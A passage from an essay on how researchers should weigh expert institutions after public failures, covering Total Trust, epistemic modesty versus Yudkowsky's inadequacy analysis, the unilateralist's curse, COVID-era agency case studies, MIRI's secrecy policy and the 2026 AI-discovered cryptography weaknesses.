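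Total Trust avoids the contradiction because it only requires people to end up on the same side of each threshold as the expert. Dorst and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks two hypotheses are equally likely and can consult an expert who would give the first 90% if it were true, and the second 80% if the second were true. In either case the expert is unsure but closer to the truth than the person is, so it makes sense to let the expert decide. Total Trust also rules out deferring to an expert who would give only 20% to whichever hypothesis was true, which a popular modification of Reflection allows.

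Dorst and colleagues proved that people totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when they expect the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure. A reasonable measure is one on which people expect to score best by reporting what they really believe. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, later found a simpler proof for the case of trusting an expert about everything. Doing better on one measure is not enough, so the agency's smaller typical error does not by itself show that the researcher should let it make every decision.

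Experts can meet the condition without being perfect. *Local Trust*, a LessWrong post based on the paper, gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. You think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learn that her forecast is 75% or higher, you move to 75%. If you learn that it is exactly 75%, you move only to 70%, because you think she is overconfident at that level. For any bet on rain, you would still rather let her choose than choose by your own 40%. You would do better still to hear her forecast and correct a forecast of 75% to 70%, so your own knowledge is still useful even though she is the better forecaster.

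A public failure may break Total Trust for some of an institution's statements and not for others. Suppose the agency rates how likely each new technique is to work on the next generation of AI models, and always says either 80% or 20%, equally often. The researcher concludes from its record that 90% of the techniques rated 80% work, but so do 35% of those rated 20%. The high ratings pass the test, but the low ratings fail it, because a researcher who hears "20%" should estimate a 35% chance that the technique works.

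This affects only some decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs 25 and prevents a loss of 100 if the technique works. The agency would install it only after a high rating, and its average cost, including losses, would be 30. A researcher who ignored the ratings would think each technique 62.5% likely to work and always install the safeguard, at a cost of 25. But if the safeguard cost 50, the agency's average cost would be 42.5 and the researcher's would be 50. Because Total Trust fails, the researcher should not leave every decision to the agency, though the agency may still decide better in many cases. Van Nostrand and Babcock's rule about the CDC's reassurances rested on a similar distinction.

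### Choosing between experts after a failure

Researchers who lose some confidence in an agency often turn to a rival expert, and then have to judge the rival as well. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five sources of evidence for a layperson who has to choose between experts:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
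- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

An outsider can compare two experts by their track records immediately after a failure, provided that the comparison covers both experts and includes their successes. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. A critic who was right about one agency's mistake may have made many other predictions that nobody remembers.

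The interests behind a statement are also fairly easy to identify. Health officials wanted to save masks for hospitals, and an AI company earns money by releasing its systems. After a failure, an agency also has an interest in protecting its reputation, and its critics may want to build their own. An interest is a reason to check a statement for slant, but it doesn't show that the statement is false.

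Counting the experts on each side takes more care, because experts who repeat someone else's view add little evidence. British officials could cite the WHO's guidance on how the virus spread, but to the extent that they had relied on it, their agreement with the WHO was not independent evidence. An outsider should look for people who reached the same conclusion from different data.

Independent appraisals can be the most informative evidence about a failure, because auditors and inquiries can obtain documents that outsiders never see, but they take a long time. American auditors published their report on the CDC's test kit in 2023, and Hallett's findings on British infection control appeared in 2026. A researcher who has to decide within weeks will usually have only the agency staff's credentials to go on, and the staff had those before the failure too.

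Experts' arguments are the hardest evidence for a layperson to use, because a confident speaker with quick answers can seem to win a debate without being right. An alignment researcher can judge arguments about AI models much better than arguments about viruses. It also helps to ask whether experts are reporting something they know or only giving an opinion. *What Do Experts Know* examines this distinction, partly through disagreement among experts.

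### What the researcher should do next

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) offers a practical version of the total evidence view. He wrote it for people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, but it works equally well for an agency. On this view, users defer strongly by default to an authority with a proven advantage. They withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the authority's proven field, if the authority shows systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that the authority has probably not considered. An isolated mistake would not meet these conditions, but a second mistake with the same cause might.

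The approaches lead to different responses in the case of the agency that predicted 6 and the researcher who predicted 10.

| Approach | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption (Zagzebski) | Believe 6. | Still believe 6 if the agency remains the better guide on this question. Otherwise stop treating it as an authority. |
| Total evidence (Lackey), using the weighting formula | Believe 6.8 if the errors are independent. | Believe about 7.4, or 6.9 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. |
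| Socratic authority (Jäger) | Ask how the agency arrived at 6. | Also ask what caused the failure and whether the same flaw affects the 6. |
| Total Trust (Dorst and colleagues) | Let the agency decide on questions where its estimates meet the condition. | Test warnings and reassurances again, and correct those that no longer meet it. |
| Choosing between experts (Goldman) | Compare the agency with its rivals on all five sources. | Update its track record, and check the rivals' records just as carefully. |

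Preemption is the least suitable of these for a researcher with relevant evidence, because a small loss of confidence in the agency can move the researcher from deferring completely to not deferring at all. It is still a good rule for someone who has no evidence of their own, or whose evidence the agency has already considered. The weighting formula responds more gradually, but it requires numbers the researcher may not have. If those numbers are mostly guesses, asking the agency what went wrong will probably improve the estimate more than refining the weights.

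## Deciding when to act against an institutional consensus

A researcher who gives an institution's judgement most of the weight can still end up disagreeing with it. This is most uncomfortable when a whole field or several agencies agree and the researcher thinks they are all wrong. Alignment researchers usually debate such cases in terms of two positions that appeared within weeks of each other in late 2017.

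### The case for modesty

Epistemic modesty means giving one's own opinion no more weight than that of any equally qualified person. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), by Gregory Lewis, makes the best-known case for it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Lewis criticized amateur epidemiologists.

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they know about one tree. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. A stranger who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because they also know they are equally good, and neither has reason to favour an estimate just because it is their own. If they disagreed about 10,000 trees, the halfway figure would on average be closer to the truth than either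 person's estimate.

Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already reflects what he knows about leaf shapes, so using that knowledge again to adjust the average would count it twice, though Adam may feel that he is throwing it away. When the other party is an expert, Lewis compares the amateur's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Preemption would replace the amateur's reasons with the expert's judgement, whereas modesty keeps the amateur's opinion in the average, but the two give almost the same answer here. Richard Ngo made a very similar argument a few days later in *Epistemic modesty* (2017).

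People who want to dismiss experts after a failure have to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" Economists may forecast badly, but that helps their critic only if the critic forecasts better. Political bias may distort the critic's views as well as the experts'. Even if the critic discredits the experts completely, another well-informed group may also disagree with him. By this standard, someone who lost faith in the CDC in February 2020 should have consulted other virologists before relying on their own judgment.

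Few philosophers accept a version of modesty as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently reject it. Lewis admits that he has no good answer, and simply exempts modesty from its own rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected that most people believe in God, while many advocates of modesty do not. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounts most believers because they did not form their opinions independently, and gives more weight to better-informed people, who are more often atheists. That is reasonable, but he has to use his own judgement to decide whose opinions count.

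### Examining the incentives

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky rejects modesty as a general policy and recommends asking what would happen to someone who noticed an institution's mistake. The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, compares the stock market with Japan's central bank.

Thousands of skilled traders search for shares with the wrong price. Anyone who finds one can make money by trading it, which pushes the price towards the right level. An amateur who thinks a large company's shares are obviously too cheap should therefore suspect his own reasoning first. The Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky believed was creating too little money, had no such correction. Only the bank's governors could change its policy, and they earned no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders who saw the mistake could not fix it, and they could not profit from it because share prices already reflected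 it. The mistake could therefore last for years even though many people knew about it.

The Bank of Japan began creating much more money in 2013, and Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3%. This is weak evidence that he was right to criticize the bank, because he calls the example cherry-picked, many things affect a country's growth, and Japanese inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target for most of the next nine years. Nobel laureates had also criticized the bank, so he had sided with some experts against others.

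Yudkowsky accepts this description and thinks such cases are typical. He compares choosing between experts to picking the winner of a race, which is much easier than winning it. He expects most people to improve substantially on their civilization's knowledge at most twice in their lives, but to be able to pick the better side in many existing disputes. His position is therefore closer to Lewis's than it first sounds, and they disagree mainly about how well an outsider can choose between experts.

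The book describes three causes of inadequacy. Decision-makers may gain nothing by getting things right. People who know about a problem may be unable to convince those who could fix it. People may also be unable to change course alone, as when scientists dislike a journal but keep publishing in it because employers value its name. If none of these causes is present, and people who spot a mistake can profit by correcting it, an outsider should expect few easy improvements.

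### The incentive test applied to one decision

In February 2020, American laboratories needed the FDA's authorization to use their own coronavirus tests, and the only authorized kit was the CDC's faulty one. An outsider could have checked whether this rule might be a lasting mistake by working through the incentives as follows.

Public laboratories knew by 10 February that the kit was giving false signals, and hospitals that had developed their own tests knew they could not use them. In an open market, a laboratory with a working test would have offered it to everyone whose kit had failed. The rule prevented this, which removed the usual reward for correcting a mistake.

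The officials who could change the rule were cautious for the usual regulatory reason: they would be blamed more for a bad test than for the lack of one. But unequal access to information probably mattered more, because the FDA was relying on the CDC's assurance that testing was adequate.

No laboratory could lawfully change course alone, but the FDA could, and it did so five days after the laboratories' association wrote to it. The agency had lacked the facts, so the best remedy for anyone who saw the problem was to tell the FDA.

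This analysis would have given an outsider good reason to take the laboratories' complaints seriously in mid-February. It would not have shown that they were correct, because a regulator with a monopoly and poor information can still make the right decision. The evidence against the rule came from the laboratories' direct reports, and the incentives only explained why nobody had acted on them.

### Sloppy cynicism

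Yudkowsky warned that people who go looking for inadequacy will find it whether or not it exists. He called this "sloppy cynicism". In one of his examples, American infants died of liver damage because a safer intravenous formula was not legally on sale in most of the country. Some parents drove for hours every month to collect the safer formula from a hospital in Boston, which is hard to explain if, as a cynic might guess, parents do not care enough about their babies to demand a better system.

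Yudkowsky has been too cynical himself. After reading attacks on string theory, he doubted that modern physicists could predict a new kind of particle, and he lost a $25 bet that they would not find the Higgs boson.

Critics of the theory object that inadequacy can explain any failure after the fact. If the FDA is too strict, its officials must have feared blame for a bad test. If it is too lax a month later, they must have feared blame for delay. Because the theory fits both results equally well, it predicts neither. Yudkowsky's answer is to make predictions in advance and bet on them. He had publicly backed his plan to treat his partner's winter depression with far brighter lights than doctors normally recommend, and it worked. One reader replied that this success means little unless we know how many of his other public positions failed. The reader is right, because although the book admits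 several failures, a few stories from one person aren't enough to calculate a success rate.

Differences between countries are a more serious problem for the incentive test. South Korea's regulator also had to authorize coronavirus tests, and its officials could also expect blame for approving a bad one, yet the country soon had several working products. In a forum debate about the American response, one participant argued that if civilization were inadequate, every country should have failed. Another replied that the theory describes a particular civilization. The first answered that we can then infer much less from it about how humanity as a whole will handle AI. That answer seems correct. Bad incentives make a mistake more likely to last, but not inevitable. The incentive test also leaves out much of what separated the two countries, such as the law South Korea changed after its MERS outbreak.

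Ngo, who had once argued for modesty, complained in 2026 that Yudkowsky's theory was "extraordinarily uncurious" about the history of the institutions it describes. He thought rationalists had spent the pandemic showing that experts were wrong about particular facts, but had seldom asked how networks of experts became so incompetent and unethical. Another forum member pointed out that Zvi Mowshowitz had written at length about officials who avoid blame. Ngo agreed that Mowshowitz did better than most, but said even he never asked how the system got that way.

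Ngo's complaint matters in practice because someone using the incentive test can miss a change that an institution's history would show. The CDC had much the same formal role in vaccine policy in 2019 and 2026, but the health secretary had replaced its whole expert panel in between. Ngo's suggestion that Western elites lied less when they cared more about honour has much less support, and another participant doubted that societies where men fought duels were a good model.

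### When the experts disagree or have not looked

Modesty is least helpful when there is no consensus. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Most explosives experts would have said no, while physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. A modest person has to decide which group the question belongs to, and may need to understand some physics to do so. Lewis suggests checking which group changes its mind after talking to the other, or what a third party decides after hearing both. One such third party was the American government, which had heard the physicists and was paying for the bomb.

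If the experts remain divided, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer. If nobody has studied the question, he suggests consulting experts in nearby fields, or imagining what a large group of reasonable people would think of one's argument. He did this when he estimated how much good a doctor does over a career, which almost nobody else had examined, and it made him less sure of his result.

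Modesty is sensible advice about confidence, but an alignment researcher often has to choose even when unsure. A researcher who is only 50% sure that a technique is dangerous still has to publish it or hold it back. The choice then depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which a researcher can't determine by being modest.

### Trusting people instead of agencies

Some researchers changed whom they trusted in response to the COVID pandemic in 2020. On 4 February, a friend asked Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, about the coronavirus. He replied two minutes later that ordinary flu was a much greater risk for now, but by the end of March both of his friend's parents had COVID.

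In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), Aaronson apologized to her and wrote that his faith in health agencies had been "catastrophically misplaced". His earlier *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* had praised Yudkowsky's account of how bureaucracies fail. But he had become more confident in his own ability to recognize individuals with good judgement. He said he would rather trust one honest medical expert whose reasoning he fully understood than an organization of a thousand open to political pressure. He still relied on experts, including virologists and a former head of the FDA.

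One commenter asked how many contrarians had been wrong, since some people will always be right by luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 commentators are good judges of new dangers, and each has an 80% chance of warning early about a real pandemic. The other 950 raise alarms at random, and each has a 10% chance of warning early. About 40 good judges and 95 lucky guessers would then give a correct warning. Someone who was right would have about a 30% chance of being a good judge, up from 5%, but would more likely have been lucky.

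Aaronson agreed that contrarians who were wrong should lose credit, and said he was multiplying his usual adjustment by about 1,000 because the matter was so important. This is a mistake because high stakes make it more valuable to find good judges without making one correct warning stronger evidence of good judgement. His approach works better when, as he also suggested, people check whether someone was right for the right reasons and on several smaller questions.

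### Learning what a biased source will not falsify

In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Scott Alexander proposed sorting an institution's statements by type. He imagines a liberal who distrusts FOX News and sees it report a mass shooting at a baseball stadium, with live footage. He argues that the liberal should believe the report, because FOX may slant the news but doesn't invent shootings, since doing so would cause a huge scandal.

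Alexander thinks experts follow similar unwritten rules. He describes Swedish researchers who faced misconduct charges after they found that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of some crimes. He considers this political bias, but he had never heard an expert state outright that immigrants to Sweden commit no more crime than natives. In his view, experts may suppress an unwelcome fact or punish those who mention it, but they seldom sign a plain falsehood. He therefore believes climate scientists when they sign plain statements that humans are warming the planet.

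A reader can estimate the limits by asking how specific a claim is, how many people could check it, and what would happen to the source if the claim were false. Alexander compares two *Washington Post* articles. One implied, on thin evidence, that Abraham Lincoln was a friend and admirer of Karl Marx, and only a few people bothered to correct it. The other said that the 2020 election was not rigged, a claim every major institution had reason to examine. By the same method, a reader would trust an AI company's score on a public test that others can rerun more than its general assurance that a system is safe.

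Alexander calls this a hard skill and admits that relying on it is "playing with fire". People who lack it may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything. Mowshowitz replied in *On Bounded Distrust* that authorities mostly followed such rules in 1995 but no longer did by 2022, and he treated the phrase "no evidence" as a warning sign.

The pandemic supports part of each view. The WHO's early statement that it knew of no evidence for masks in public was worded in a way that readers should treat with caution. But its claim that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" was specific, unqualified and wrong, and the rules should have made such a claim unlikely. Few people could check it quickly at the time. Bounded distrust is therefore useful for estimating how likely a statement is to be true, but even a plain statement can be false when checking is slow.

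### The unilateralist's curse

Acting on a dissenting opinion, unlike only holding one, can impose it on everyone else. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where any one of several well-meaning parties can do something that affects everyone, so the most optimistic party decides for all of them. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and imported them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

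If each of *N* parties has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be safe, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The harmful act will probably happen even if every group is careful and means well. To keep the overall risk at 10%, each group would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%. The risk is lower if the groups tend to make the same mistakes, and it would be only 10% if they always agreed.

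Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. The groups can share their evidence before anyone acts. If they cannot talk to each other, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting than it would if it alone could act. In one version of their model, a lone party should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two parties the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1, the size of the typical error in a single estimate. The groups can also follow what Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought", letting a law, an existing institution or a vote decide while each keeps its own opinion.

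Requiring a majority of six among the ten groups cuts the chance that the harmful act goes ahead from 65% to about one in 7,000. But votes also stop useful acts. If an act is beneficial and each group has a 40% chance of recognizing this, at least one group would act 99% of the time, while a majority would approve only 17% of the time. Giving every group a veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic group then decides.

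*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that a general rule of conformity would do more harm than good. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Fear of punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage most people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, though they suspect that people remember successful rebels better than failed ones.

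Some of the historical examples also do not fit the model. The curse arises when people share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Slave owners did not share Tubman's goal, so their disapproval was not evidence that her actions would harm the people she helped. Semmelweis's colleagues shared his goal of keeping patients alive, but they could have stopped washing their hands if it had not worked. The case for conformity is strongest when the people who object share one's aims, can judge the matter, and could not undo the result.

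### Believing, saying and acting

One reader of the essay against conformity proposed the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Separating thought from action in this way resolves much of the dispute between Lewis and Yudkowsky. Holding a dissenting belief, voicing it and acting on it have different downsides, so they need different amounts of evidence.

To hold a dissenting belief, a person needs only evidence that favours it after they have given other people's judgements their proper weight. If the belief is wrong, it harms nobody else, and they can change it the next day. Lewis recommends tracking two probabilities, one based on how things look to oneself and one that takes everybody's opinion into account. Adam's would be 80% and 60%.

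People can voice a dissenting view without being confident that it is correct. If everyone stayed silent out of modesty, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. Lewis thinks people should usually report the estimate they held before adjusting for other people's opinions, because the adjusted estimate already includes those opinions. Suppose Adam puts the probability of a claim at 80% and Beatrice puts it at 40%, but she moves to 60% after hearing him and announces only the 60%. Charlie, who independently thinks 40%, averages the three figures and gets 60%. The average of their original estimates is only 53%, because Charlie's average counts part of Adam's opinion twice.

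Speakers owe their listeners an honest label, such as "this is my own reading, and most specialists disagree," and reasons that others can check. Lewis adds that publishing a new argument is the best way to test it, because experts will change their minds if it is as strong as its author thinks. This holds only when the information is harmless. Publishing instructions for a weapon is an action and has to meet the standard for action.

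Deciding whether to act requires weighing the possible gains against the possible losses. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that releasing a tool would be beneficial, and that the release would do 10 units of good if the researcher is right and 60 units of harm if not. The expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −4, so the researcher should not release the tool, even though it is probably beneficial in the researcher's view. With these stakes, release makes sense only if the researcher's probability of being right is above 60/70, or about 86%.

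The researcher should also ask whether others had the same chance to act and declined, and why. Suppose the researcher is 80% confident that the tool is beneficial, but two other groups have independently judged it harmful. If each group has a 90% chance of recognizing a harmful tool and a 30% chance of wrongly condemning a beneficial one, the researcher's confidence should fall to about 31%. Groups that never considered whether the tool was harmful provide no such evidence.

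Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist in Seattle, and her colleagues had to make all of these choices in February 2020. They had been collecting nasal swabs for a flu study, and they suspected that the coronavirus was already spreading locally. They asked officials for permission to test the swabs for it. The officials refused because the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and the participants had not consented to this. The team began testing anyway on 25 February and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently. Officials later told the team to stop.

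Chu's team had a good case for acting because it had first made its argument to the people who could give permission, each week of delay let the virus spread further, and another laboratory could recheck any positive result. The missing consent still counts against the decision, even though the team succeeded. A researcher who wants to post a dangerous technique online has a much weaker case, even if the committee that forbids it is just as mistaken, because nobody can recall the technique once others have copied it.

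## Setting the norm on secrecy

A published technique can't be taken back, so a researcher may have good reason to withhold one even when the committee asking for secrecy is not very reliable. But secrecy can become permanent by default, because outsiders can't object to a decision they never hear about. Before following a secrecy rule, a researcher should find out what it protects and when it ends.

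### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Institutions may keep knowledge secret for safety, because others could use it to do harm, as with a flaw in a bank's software. They may also keep discussions private so that staff and advisers speak frankly. This can serve safety too, since an engineer who fears public blame may not report a fault. Staying ahead of competitors is a legitimate reason for secrecy, and an employment contract may oblige a researcher to respect it, but it has nothing to do with safety. At an AI company these motives are easy to confuse, because the details of a training method could help both a criminal and a rival.

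Secrecy does harm mainly by making mistakes last longer, because fewer people can spot them. It also stops outsiders from compiling an accurate track record for an institution. Suppose a company's systems pass ten safety tests and fail ten, and the company publishes nine of the passes and two of the failures. Outsiders see a pass rate of 82% when the true rate is 50%, and they can't correct for the difference unless they know how the company chose what to publish.

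### Openness and secrecy during the pandemic

The release of the SARS-CoV-2 genome was an especially useful case of openness. On 3 January 2020, China's health commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had worked out the sequence by 5 January, and on 11 January Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney who worked with Zhang, posted it online with Zhang's agreement. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

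Scientists elsewhere could now start work without a sample of the virus. On 13 January, the day the WHO posted the German test protocol, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized the genetic sequence for their vaccine. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later.

The genome could have been misused. In February a Swiss team used it to rebuild live virus from synthetic DNA. But the virus was already spreading, so a malicious person would have gained little from making more of it, while everyone developing tests and vaccines gained a great deal from having the genome. By the same reasoning, secrecy could be better for a dangerous virus that was not in circulation.

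Britain was slower to publish its scientific advice. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) normally released its minutes only after an emergency ended. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Parliament in April 2020 that keeping members' names private protected them from threats and lobbying. The government published most of the names in May, after the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings had attended SAGE meetings, and the minutes at the end of that month.

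By then the most important decisions had been made. According to the minutes, SAGE thought on 16 March that cases might be doubling every five or six days. A week later it put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days. Over two weeks, cases would grow about sixfold at the first rate and about 16-fold at the second. Outsiders were making their own estimates from public figures, and some might have challenged SAGE's estimate sooner if they had seen it. Vallance's concern about frank advice was reasonable, but it didn't require months of delay. The minutes generally recorded conclusions without attributing remarks to individuals, and SAGE kept meeting after it began to publish them regularly.

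The CDC's review of its own performance is a more disputed case. In August 2022 the agency's director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted that "our performance did not reliably meet expectations". *Review finds CDC mishandled COVID-19 pandemic response* (Pezenik and Haslett, 2022) was based on a fact sheet obtained by ABC News. James Macrae, an official from another health agency, conducted about 120 interviews for the main part of the review. At the start of October, the trade article *CDC to translate data into easy to understand new policy* (2022) still described his report as unpublished. Daniel Pollock, a former CDC branch chief who had worked on its COVID response, later complained that the agency had released only a high-level summary. He argued that hiding the methods and findings would stop the agency from learning from its mistakes.

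The charge that the CDC hid the whole review is doubtful, because the CDC states in its own summary that Macrae's report "is included in full as Appendix A". The report may have been short, and Pollock may have wanted the evidence behind it. An agency can have good reason to withhold the names of staff who criticized their managers, but that reason doesn't extend to the criticisms themselves.

These cases favour openness, but they are not a fair sample, because a secret that prevented a disaster may never become public.

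### An alignment institute stops publishing

AI researchers normally post their papers online as soon as they finish them. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its research private. Under the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about dangerous research.

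MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and it couldn't predict who would benefit from the results. Some ideas improve safety without making anything more powerful. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't speed it up. Other ideas are more like probability theory, which helped people invent modern image recognition long afterwards. Since an idea's consequences might take years to appear, MIRI wanted to be able to delay publication for a long time.

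It also reported that its researchers thought more freely at closed retreats, where they could mention an idea without first judging whether it was safe to share. And it saw little point in writing up half-formed ideas that few outsiders wanted. This last reason supports not writing papers, but not refusing to answer a colleague's questions.

MIRI conceded that the policy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. It expected these drawbacks to be "substantial", but thought its research would still go considerably faster overall.

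Critics focused on trust. A reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors accepted that some research may have to be secret, but pointed out that an institute with nothing worth publishing would look the same from outside. If donors insisted on seeing results, they might push researchers into revealing something dangerous, but otherwise they could end up funding people who did no work. The reviewer suggested letting a few major donors read the secret research and vouch for it. This would give other donors some evidence, as long as the major donors were willing to report bad news.

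Secrecy between colleagues drew stronger objections. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that researchers were told not to ask what others were working on, so that no one would have to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, an executive was supposed to connect people with similar projects. Her time at MIRI predates the 2018 policy, and other people disputed parts of her essay. Some commenters defended such rules by comparing them with those of armies and intelligence agencies, where even trusted staff learn only what their work requires, because anyone can make a mistake.

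One critic replied that after COVID the practice of mainstream organizations was no longer a strong argument, since many of them had worked against their own stated missions. Another participant called this "a pretty weird and weak argument", and that objection holds for most of the pandemic's failures. Bad advice on masks, for example, doesn't show that restricting information is a bad idea. But one failure is relevant to MIRI's rule. The FDA lacked regular contact with the laboratories that were having trouble with the CDC's kit, and an institute that routes all such contact through one executive risks the same problem.

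In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Nate Soares reported that the private research he was most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI kept most of its other research private too, but published some, including a new mathematical framework for thinking about agents. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy work and public communication would probably take priority over research. The secrecy policy seems to have faded as MIRI's work changed.

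Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since MIRI was also pessimistic about most of the alignment research that other groups had published. But outsiders couldn't find flaws while the work was going on, and they still can't learn much from it. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked for a list of its projects and their costs, but only the hours and type of work for dangerous projects. An employee, speaking personally, replied that one large research push had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing", and that the institute seemed well calibrated about its chances of success. Outsiders can't check that last claim without a list. The employee also said that MIRI didn't publish one because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each of them, not because it feared speeding up AI. That may be a sensible way to run a research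 group, but it isn't a safety reason for withholding a list.

Conjecture, an alignment company, published its internal rules on dangerous information partly so that others could hold it to them. Publishing such rules has almost no downside, because they reveal no research, and it lets outsiders notice when an organization breaks them.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much of this cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are very slow to solve without a secret key, and a weakness can give an attacker a faster way to solve them. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms or disclose their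 methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who had argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. Her reason was that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

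To judge what the companies withheld, or any similar decision, a researcher can ask:

1. What harm could the information cause?
2. Who could cause it?
3. Who could prevent it, and what do they need to know?
4. How soon will others find the same thing?
5. What date or event will end the secrecy?

Here an attacker might be able to use the method to read private messages or forge digital signatures. At first only people with very strong AI models or rare expertise could do so, but publishing the method would let many more try. The danger was serious and specific, so there was a good case for withholding the method.

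Prevention is harder than usual because every organization that uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. Telling the government alone would therefore not have been enough. On 2 December the NSA publicly called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography in national security systems. The same day, eight technology companies urged all organizations to move as soon as possible (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

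The answer to the fourth question is worrying. Two companies made such discoveries within months, although they didn't reveal whether they had found the same weaknesses. They also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". If attackers have a probability *h* of finding a flaw in any given month, and organizations need *T* months to replace their systems, the expected number of months in which attackers can use the flaw is

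*T* − (1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>)/*h*.

Suppose that *h* is 5% and that organizations take 12 months to finish the replacement once warned. If the finders publish everything immediately, attackers have all 12 months. If the finders issue a warning but withhold the method, the attackers' expected time falls to about 2.8 months. If they keep the whole matter secret, and organizations therefore take 48 months, it rises to nearly 30 months, which is much worse than under full publication. A warning without the method may persuade fewer people to hurry, but with these figures it is still better than full publication as long as the replacement takes less than about 27 months.

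The warning was vague. Ma quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two very common methods, could be at risk. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the government's notices of 2 December also seemed to differ. The NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint notice from three agencies found no immediate and widespread one. Both could be true, since a weakness may matter for state secrets long before it matters for ordinary shoppers. But a hospital with a limited budget would struggle to decide what to replace first.

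Outsiders could still draw some conclusions without seeing the mathematics. The companies brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is better evidence than a press release because it is expensive. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *The Record*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse was near. That reading is fair, but it depends on the judgement of people who have seen the evidence and can't share it.

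The reported request for a pause raises a different question, because an institution can stop publishing without stopping work. A pause would leave fewer secrets for spies to steal and fewer new attacks to defend against while organizations are still replacing old systems. But researchers in other countries would continue. The world is also about to rely much more on the post-quantum standards, so this is the best time to look for weaknesses in them. Goldwasser has the stronger argument unless the NSA has evidence that the companies can't keep their findings safe. If it does, tighter security would be a more direct remedy than a pause.

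The companies did not answer the last question. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they will not publish their methods, and they announced no date for reconsidering this. They could commit to naming the algorithms once the most critical systems have moved, and to reviewing the rest every six months, continuing the secrecy only if somebody could still give a reason for it.

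### What computer security does about deadlines

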